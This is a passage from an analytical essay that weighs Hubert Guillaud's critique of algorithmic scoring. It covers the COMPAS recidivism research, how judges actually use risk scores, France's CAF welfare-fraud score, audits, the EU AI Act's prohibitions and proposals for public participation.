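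*Accused People*, a page in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, describes COMPAS as less accurate than random untrained people. That is a little too strong, because the average volunteer did slightly worse than COMPAS and only the volunteers' pooled answers did slightly better. Elsewhere, the database more fairly describes the algorithm as no better than the volunteers.

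Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues challenged the comparison in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020). They repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people in three other datasets. The gap was especially large when volunteers were not told immediately whether they were right. Judges rarely get immediate feedback, so this version is closer to a courtroom. Algorithms also gained more from additional information about each defendant, which people struggled to use well.

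Lin and colleagues weaken the claim that anyone can match a risk score, but COMPAS still predicted no better in Broward County than a simple equation that Dressel and Farid also tested. The equation used only age and the number of previous convictions, and it was right 67 percent of the time, about as often as the pooled volunteers. A court could publish it on one line, and a defendant could check the result by hand. To justify its secrecy, COMPAS must predict better than the equation, just as PredPol had to predict better than a plain map.

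### What judges do with the number

AI for Humanity, the 2018 French national report on AI, says COMPAS kept Black prisoners in detention who would probably not have reoffended. ProPublica measured errors in the scores but did not show that those errors kept anyone in detention, since a score affects detention only if a judge acts on it.

Christin studied whether judges rely on risk scores. According to Stanford News (2017), she had been gathering information on three American criminal courts and one French court since 2015. She interviewed judges, defence lawyers and probation officers, among others. She provisionally found that professionals in the American courts, one on each coast and one in Texas, distrust the scores and seldom use them. Judges with thirty years' experience asked her why they should defer to a black box that considers the same facts as they do. Clerks printed the scores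 and put them in the file, but they had little influence on the decision.

The scores mattered more in plea bargaining, which Christin says settles 97 percent of cases. Prosecutors cited a high score to press defence lawyers into accepting a prison term. Defendants and their lawyers often cannot see the score, so a prosecutor may be citing a figure they cannot check. Pretrial staff who enter the data also learned which answers affected the score most and could change an 8 to a 10, or a 4 to a 1, so some of the judge's power passed to them. In *Algorithms in practice*, Christin calls this gap between intended and actual use "decoupling".

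Later studies support her account. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, found that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignore a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. She attributes this less to fear of machines than to local court habits, poor communication with judges, and changes that left the tool providing little information. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), the sociologist Sino Esthappan found that judges in four large American courts used pretrial scores selectively, for example to get through routine cases quickly or to share the blame for releasing someone. Some set low scores aside when the charge was domestic or sexual violence.

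These studies make possible bias in COMPAS less worrying, because a biased score does less damage if judges ignore it. But they also raise the worry that judges may cite a score only when it suits them, which can make a decision they had already made look scientific.

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested how risk scores affect decisions by asking 554 people online to estimate defendants' risk, some with an algorithm's score and some without. The score made the estimates more accurate, but participants who saw it still did worse than the algorithm alone. They could not judge how accurate the algorithm was, or how accurate they were themselves. In response to the score, they also raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones.

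Green and Chen's 2021 experiment with 2,140 people then examined decisions as well as estimates. Participants who saw a score gave more weight to risk when deciding whom to detain, and less to other considerations such as the defendant's freedom. This shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent. The participants were not judges and nobody went to jail, so the effect may differ in size in court. But the experiment shows that a score can change what people value in a decision, an effect that cannot be detected by testing only the score's accuracy.

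Green came to this subject through his work as a data scientist. In *Ben Green on Algorithmic Realism*, Green (2026) recalls helping to build an algorithm to prevent gun violence, then seeing police departments use similar systems to arrest people at risk instead of supporting them. His dissertation examined algorithms that met the technical standards for accuracy and fairness but could still do harm in use. In *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, Hendrix (2026) sums up Green's answer as judging an algorithm by its effects in practice.

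Guillaud takes this change of perspective from Green. In his review of Green's book, he heads the part on decision-making "passer de l'humain dans la boucle à l'algorithme dans la boucle" (moving from the human in the loop to the algorithm in the loop). "Human in the loop" usually describes an automated process that a person supervises. Green starts with the person's decision and asks whether an algorithm improves it. This question is a better basis for criticising COMPAS than Guillaud's remark that calculations usually fail, because it applies even to a score that predicts well. Answering it also requires comparing judges' decisions with and without the score.

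### The case for scores over unaided judges

That comparison does not always favour judges. The Appeal, an American publication on criminal justice, argues that judges make important decisions every day and that their discretion is dangerous if they are biased against a defendant. Judges also differ from one another, so a defendant's freedom may depend on who is on duty, whereas a scoring tool at least gives identical files the same score.

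The strongest evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues. They trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand bail decisions in New York City. Researchers can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they used the fact that similar cases go to judges of different strictness. They took the defendants a lenient judge had released and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail, until the overall detention rate matched a strict judge's. They could then compare the algorithm's results with the strict judge's, using defendants whose behaviour they had observed.

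The researchers estimated that the algorithm could cut the number of people in jail by up to 42 percent with no increase in crime, or cut crime by up to 25 percent with the same number in jail. Crime in this study mainly meant missed court dates. Judges were releasing many of the defendants the algorithm rated riskiest while jailing others with much lower risk. The researchers also found that the algorithm could reduce detention without increasing racial disparities.

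This is a serious argument for anyone who wants fewer people in jail, as many critics of COMPAS do. Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang found in 2018 that pretrial detention makes defendants more likely to plead guilty and less likely to hold a regular job later. It prevented some crime before trial but increased crime afterwards by roughly the same amount.

But Kleinberg and colleagues' estimate assumes that courts follow the algorithm. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose only slightly, then fell back as judges returned to old habits. Defenders of scores can blame the judges for this. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the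 algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10 percent did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, reports evidence in judges' favour from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score based on age and criminal history, in a random half of cases. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail significantly more accurate. The researchers also estimated that replacing the judge with the score would have made the decisions worse.

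The Dane County trial does not refute Kleinberg and colleagues, because it tested a short checklist, while their New York algorithm learned from a very large file of local cases. But the trial measured what a tool did in a working court, and their figures estimate what a better tool might do if judges followed it. A court would need to run a similar trial before claiming the New York benefits for its own score.

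## From police and courts to a critique of scoring

Guillaud's objections to police forecasts and to COMPAS are part of a broader argument against scoring, the subject of his 2025 book. He had already made much of this argument when Berthier (2021) asked him, in *Une politique numérique de gauche est-elle possible ?*, whether the left could have its own digital policy. He answered that governments automate to save money and control people, that their calculations often use bad data, and that refining a calculation may not bring more justice. In 2022 he applied this reasoning to the score that France's family benefits offices, the CAF, use to choose whom to check. His 2026 articles focus more on remedies.

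### Rationing and control

Guillaud told Berthier that governments automate welfare above all to reduce the number of people who receive it. His main evidence is what they choose to automate. He puts benefit fraud in France at 1 to 10 billion euros and tax fraud at 100 billion or more, yet says convictions for benefit fraud have outnumbered those for tax fraud since 2016. He also asks why agencies don't use their data to find people who don't claim the benefits they are owed. The charity Secours catholique estimates that, on average, 30 percent of eligible people don't claim.

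This resembles Christin's objection that courts have risk scores for petty crime and none for financial crime. But Guillaud goes too far when he says that France builds no systems to track tax evasion. Since 2014, the French tax administration has mined data to choose whom to inspect. If benefit claimants are still convicted more often, the reason must partly be how prosecutors and inspectors treat benefit fraud and tax evasion.

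Some of the police and court cases fit this premise better than others. PredPol did serve as a means of control, but commanders used it to supervise their own officers as well as to direct patrols. A risk score could even reduce control, since Kleinberg and colleagues' New York algorithm might have let judges jail fewer people without increasing crime. Guillaud describes a common use of scores, but governments could choose a different one.

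Some rationing is also unavoidable. La Vie des idées (2024), in a review of a book by David Robinson, gives the examples of donated organs, places on selective courses and homes. If officials refuse to calculate who should receive a kidney, a doctor must still choose by some other rule, because there are too few kidneys. This objection is weaker in the case of the CAF, because benefits are legal entitlements and so one family's payment does not use up another's. The CAF's score allocates inspectors' time, which is scarce.

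### Bad data and wrong results

In the same interview, Guillaud says that welfare calculations often run on wrong or incomplete information, with too little concern for the people harmed. Drawing on Kate Crawford, who studies the AI industry, he told Souveraine Tech that scores have objectives but are not objective. The police and court examples support this point well, because both kinds of tool use police records as a measure of crime.

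Welfare agencies have a similar problem, because a record of an overpayment does not show whether the claimant lied. Suppose each income declaration has a 2 percent chance of containing an honest mistake that leads to an overpayment. A worker on a fixed salary files one declaration a year, and a lone parent with irregular shifts files four. The chance of at least one mistake is 2 percent for the worker and almost 8 percent for the lone parent (1 − 0.98⁴). A score trained on past overpayments would correctly rate the lone parent as about four times as likely to be overpaid, although neither has cheated. If inspectors treat that rating as a sign of fraud, they will suspect people because their circumstances require them to file more declarations.

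Guillaud has less support for his claim that calculations are usually wrong. He cites the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused some 26,000 families of fraud. The scandal shows how much harm one system can do, but one case is little evidence of how often systems fail. COMPAS was right more often than wrong, and about as accurate as Dressel and Farid's volunteers.

Caseworkers discriminate too. An official who picks files on a hunch may single out lone parents as often as a score does, and leaves no formula to examine. Outsiders can test a published score, and the agency can correct it. Guillaud doubts that openness helps much. He told Berthier the trouble is that data and calculations, whether private or public, reduce reality to something a computer can process and a human no longer can. That fairly describes a system with hundreds of variables, but not the two-variable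 equation that matched COMPAS. And access to the CAF's source code later gave critics some of their best evidence.

### The CAF score

The CAF pay family, housing and other benefits, and check claimants' files in several ways. Guillaud told Souveraine Tech that a change in income of as little as 50 or 100 euros could trigger an automatic check, and that the CAF also graded families by risk. He put the total number of checks in 2020 at 32 million. That figure covers all automated checks, so it does not measure how many families the score singled out.

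He relied on a report by Changer de Cap, an association that defends claimants. In three quarters of the cases it observed, a check led the CAF to suspend all of a person's benefits, including those not under examination. People who contact such an association are usually in difficulty, so the proportion among all claimants is probably lower. Even so, a suspension can leave a family unable to pay its rent while the CAF checks a small discrepancy.

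Guillaud objected that the score targeted mainly the poorest, that claimants knew neither their score nor how the CAF calculated it, and that nobody audited its fairness or effects. Outsiders soon did some of this auditing. According to MIT Technology Review, the researcher Soizic Pénicaud joined the newsroom Lighthouse Reports in 2023 to examine the source code of three related models. The team found that the models unfairly singled out lone parents and disabled claimants. Fifteen NGOs then sued the agency. The case was ongoing, according to the notes to *Tres Publique*, a November 2025 podcast episode with Pénicaud.

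Like COMPAS, the CAF score grades a person by how people with similar characteristics turned out, and makes it hard for that person to see how the grade was reached. Chouldechova's formula applies to both scores. If lone parents are overpaid more often than other claimants, a score that is equally reliable for both groups and misses the same share of overpayments in each will flag a larger share of the lone parents whose files are in order.

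The CAF score differs from COMPAS mainly because it estimates something that has already happened. An inspector can check the file to find out whether the office paid too much, and the claimant can respond with payslips. A defendant has no comparable evidence about the next two years. A court that detains someone also loses the chance to learn whether that person would have reoffended, whereas the CAF can check a random sample of files, whatever their scores, and count its own mistakes. The CAF score is therefore much easier to test, and the agency has less excuse for leaving the testing to outsiders.

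Claimants are also worse off than defendants, who normally appear before a judge, often with a lawyer. The families in Changer de Cap's cases lost their income through an administrative decision. Eric Loomis lost his appeal against the use of his COMPAS score, but he at least knew the court had consulted it.

A welfare score can also create a feedback loop. Jonniaux (2026), in *France Travail utilise un algorithme IA pour repérer et contrôler les chômeurs*, reports that the national employment agency is testing an algorithm, trained on 60,000 past checks, that sorts jobseekers' files by 26 criteria. If staff had chosen the files for those checks because the people already looked suspicious, the algorithm would learn whom staff tend to suspect, much as a police forecast can reflect where officers tend to patrol. New checks on the people it flags would add to the same pattern. Training on randomly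 chosen files would largely avoid this.

Guillaud is also concerned about services sharing their files. In 2021 he warned that a decision in one connected service could set off exclusions in others, and argued for keeping the powers of different authorities separate. La Quadrature du Net (2026) revealed an example in 2025, when it reported that the CAF had checked claimants at the request of the police, through local anti-fraud committees known as CODAF. In November 2026 the group went to court to challenge the protocols that govern these exchanges. Cooperation may help uncover organised fraud that no single office would notice, but it also means that police suspicion can lead to a benefits check for someone who has not been convicted of anything.

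### Green's formalism and realism

Guillaud doubts that better calculations would solve these problems. He gave Berthier the example of sorting school-leavers, where officials could adjust each pupil's average for the level of the class and keep adding refinements. He feared that these refinements would not produce fairness, and that political reform would come to mean only changing formulas. The dispute over COMPAS gives him some support. Northpointe and ProPublica argued about which error rates should be equal, but answering that would not settle whether a court should detain anyone because of a forecast.

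The best reply also comes from school admissions. According to a 2021 essay in La Vie des idées on Parcoursup, the French platform for higher education admissions, algorithms can give working-class pupils a better chance of entering selective courses, depending on their settings. If so, choosing the settings is a political decision, and critics who dismiss it as technical leave it to the people who already control the system. Guillaud is still right that no setting can create more places.

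He finds a more practical approach in Ben Green's work. In Guillaud's account, "algorithmic formalism" judges an algorithm by its mathematical properties and leaves out the social setting in which people use it. A formalist can show that a score is accurate, or that its errors are equal across groups, without learning what officials do with it. "Algorithmic realism" starts with a problem in the world and treats the algorithm as one possible way to solve it.

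Green drew three rules for data scientists from his time with Boston's ambulance service. Before analysing any data, they should study how a service operates and what difficulties it faces. Their analysis should meet needs that people have expressed, and a simple analysis that does this is as good as a sophisticated one. They should work with others, because much of what improves a public service lies outside their training. Guillaud sums up Green's advice on inequality as a move from measures of fairness to "interventions structurelles" (structural interventions).

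At the CAF, a formalist might adjust the score until it wrongly flagged lone parents no more often than other claimants. A realist would ask why their files contain more mistakes, and might simplify the declarations. Guillaud had proposed something similar in 2021. He complained that recalculating housing benefit every three months left people who depend on 150 or 200 euros a month unable to plan, and suggested calculating entitlements once a year, from whichever period favoured the claimant. Recalculating less often would also reduce the opportunities for error.

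That reform would probably cost the state more, which reveals a tension between Guillaud's views and Green's. If governments automate welfare mainly to cut spending, as Guillaud believes, few will hire a data scientist who recommends spending more. Green's manual is useful to public bodies that already want to help the people they serve, but claimants and defendants need another way to put pressure on the rest.

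### Audits

Guillaud was harsher about reform in 2021 than he is now. He told Berthier then that efforts to build a better digital industry had changed nothing. In *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech*, Guillaud (2026) praised the essayist Irénée Régnauld for rejecting the simplifications of both technology's enthusiasts and its outright opponents. Guillaud's cautious support for audits fits this later position.

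The book *Auditing AI* defines an audit as a rigorous, systematic evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to a system. Auditors can often do this from outside the system by observing its results, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. Guillaud opens his review by warning that audits have become the main instrument of AI regulation everywhere, and that they may become the only one and grow less effective the more they are used.

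An auditor who tests a score against a standard does not normally question the standard. An audit could therefore find that the CAF score flags too many lone parents, and a corrected version could then pass, even if the state continued to scrutinise poor families more closely than rich taxpayers.

Guillaud's complaint about Facebook's small fine is less convincing, because he also reports that the company had to remove the feature that allowed discriminatory advertising and accept regular independent audits. These obligations matter more than the fine. In an older case he recounts, American Airlines gave its own flights priority in the Sabre booking system. Competitors demanded an audit, and regulators eventually required public rules for ranking flights. In both cases the audit led to changes because a public authority could force the company to act on it.

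### Bans

Unlike most audits, a ban can address a system's purpose. In 2021, Guillaud called prohibition the one remedy that societies had hardly tried. He had little faith in softer legal limits, noting that French police used facial recognition more than 1,000 times a day even though the law allowed it only in cases of "absolute necessity".

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, when the assessment is "based solely" on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The article exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

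Because of these limits, most of the tools that concern Guillaud are not clearly banned. The prohibition covers predictions about individuals, so it generally does not apply to a map of expected burglaries such as PredPol's. A score that combines profiling with other evidence about a person may be lawful as a "high-risk" system, subject to safeguards. Article 5 also bans some social scoring, including scores that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, but a court would have to decide whether a particular welfare score falls under that ban.

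In *‘Predictive’ Policing in France* (2025), La Quadrature du Net calls for a much broader law that would ban predictive policing outright, including forecasts about places. The group had asked ministries, local authorities and the data protection regulator for documents, but few of its requests succeeded. Police forces can hardly expect the public to trust tools whose workings and results they keep secret. Edicia, the supplier of Smart Police, claims on its website to have sold the system to more than 350 municipal forces.

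Secrecy is a better reason to suspend these tools than to ban every version of them. A total ban would also stop a police force from using burglary forecasts based on victims' reports, where the feedback problem is much smaller. A law could instead require suppliers to show, in a public trial, that their software does better than an ordinary map. Judging by the evidence about PredPol, many might fail. This rule would not resolve Guillaud's civil liberties objection.

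In *La surveillance ou le progrès social*, Guillaud (2026) relays an article by Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney, who argue that societies can still decide against mass surveillance by AI, partly by banning facial recognition. He is less confident than they are that legislators will choose bans, because mass surveillance undermines the foundations of democratic society. If people become afraid to protest, they are less able to win the laws that would protect them.

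ICTjournal's *TA-SWISS préconise d'encadrer le scoring social en Suisse* (2026) describes a Swiss study of scoring by public authorities, which recommends banning certain forms of surveillance and keeping administrative decisions under human control. But participants in Green and Chen's experiment on court risk scores could not tell how accurate a score was, so an official who merely approves each result may catch few errors.

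### Public participation

Guillaud's preferred remedy is more public debate about which technologies to develop and which to refuse. He told Souveraine Tech that such debates usually take place among experts. He wanted them held in workplaces, in particular industries and among the public, on the model of France's citizens' convention on climate. He accepted that participants would need good information, because the systems are complicated.

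Kidney transplant allocation shows how this might work. Guillaud titled his 2025 reading of Robinson's book on the subject "Il est temps de faire entrer les voix des gens dans le code" (it is time to bring people's voices into the code). In his review of *Auditing AI*, he describes kidney allocation as a continuing dialogue in which doctors and patients monitor the calculation and correct it as medical knowledge changes.

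Patients and transplant doctors broadly want as many people as possible to recover, but defendants and prosecutors want different things, and a benefits inspector is looking for mistakes that the claimant would have to repay. Wider participation could also produce harsher systems. Guillaud observes that the public is increasingly convinced of the need for video surveillance, which he considers useless. A general vote might likewise support COMPAS or the CAF score. To protect the people being scored, legislators would have to give defendants and claimants a specific say in the design, or a right to refuse certain uses, that a majority could not easily remove.

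Until they have such powers, claimants mostly have to contest decisions one at a time. Espace de droits, a website backed by Changer de Cap, Amnesty International's French foundation and a housing charity, helps them appeal, request an explanation or obtain their data. The Défenseur des droits' *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024) also covers the rights of people who use automated public services. An appeal can restore a family's benefits, but the family must first know that an algorithm was used in the decision.
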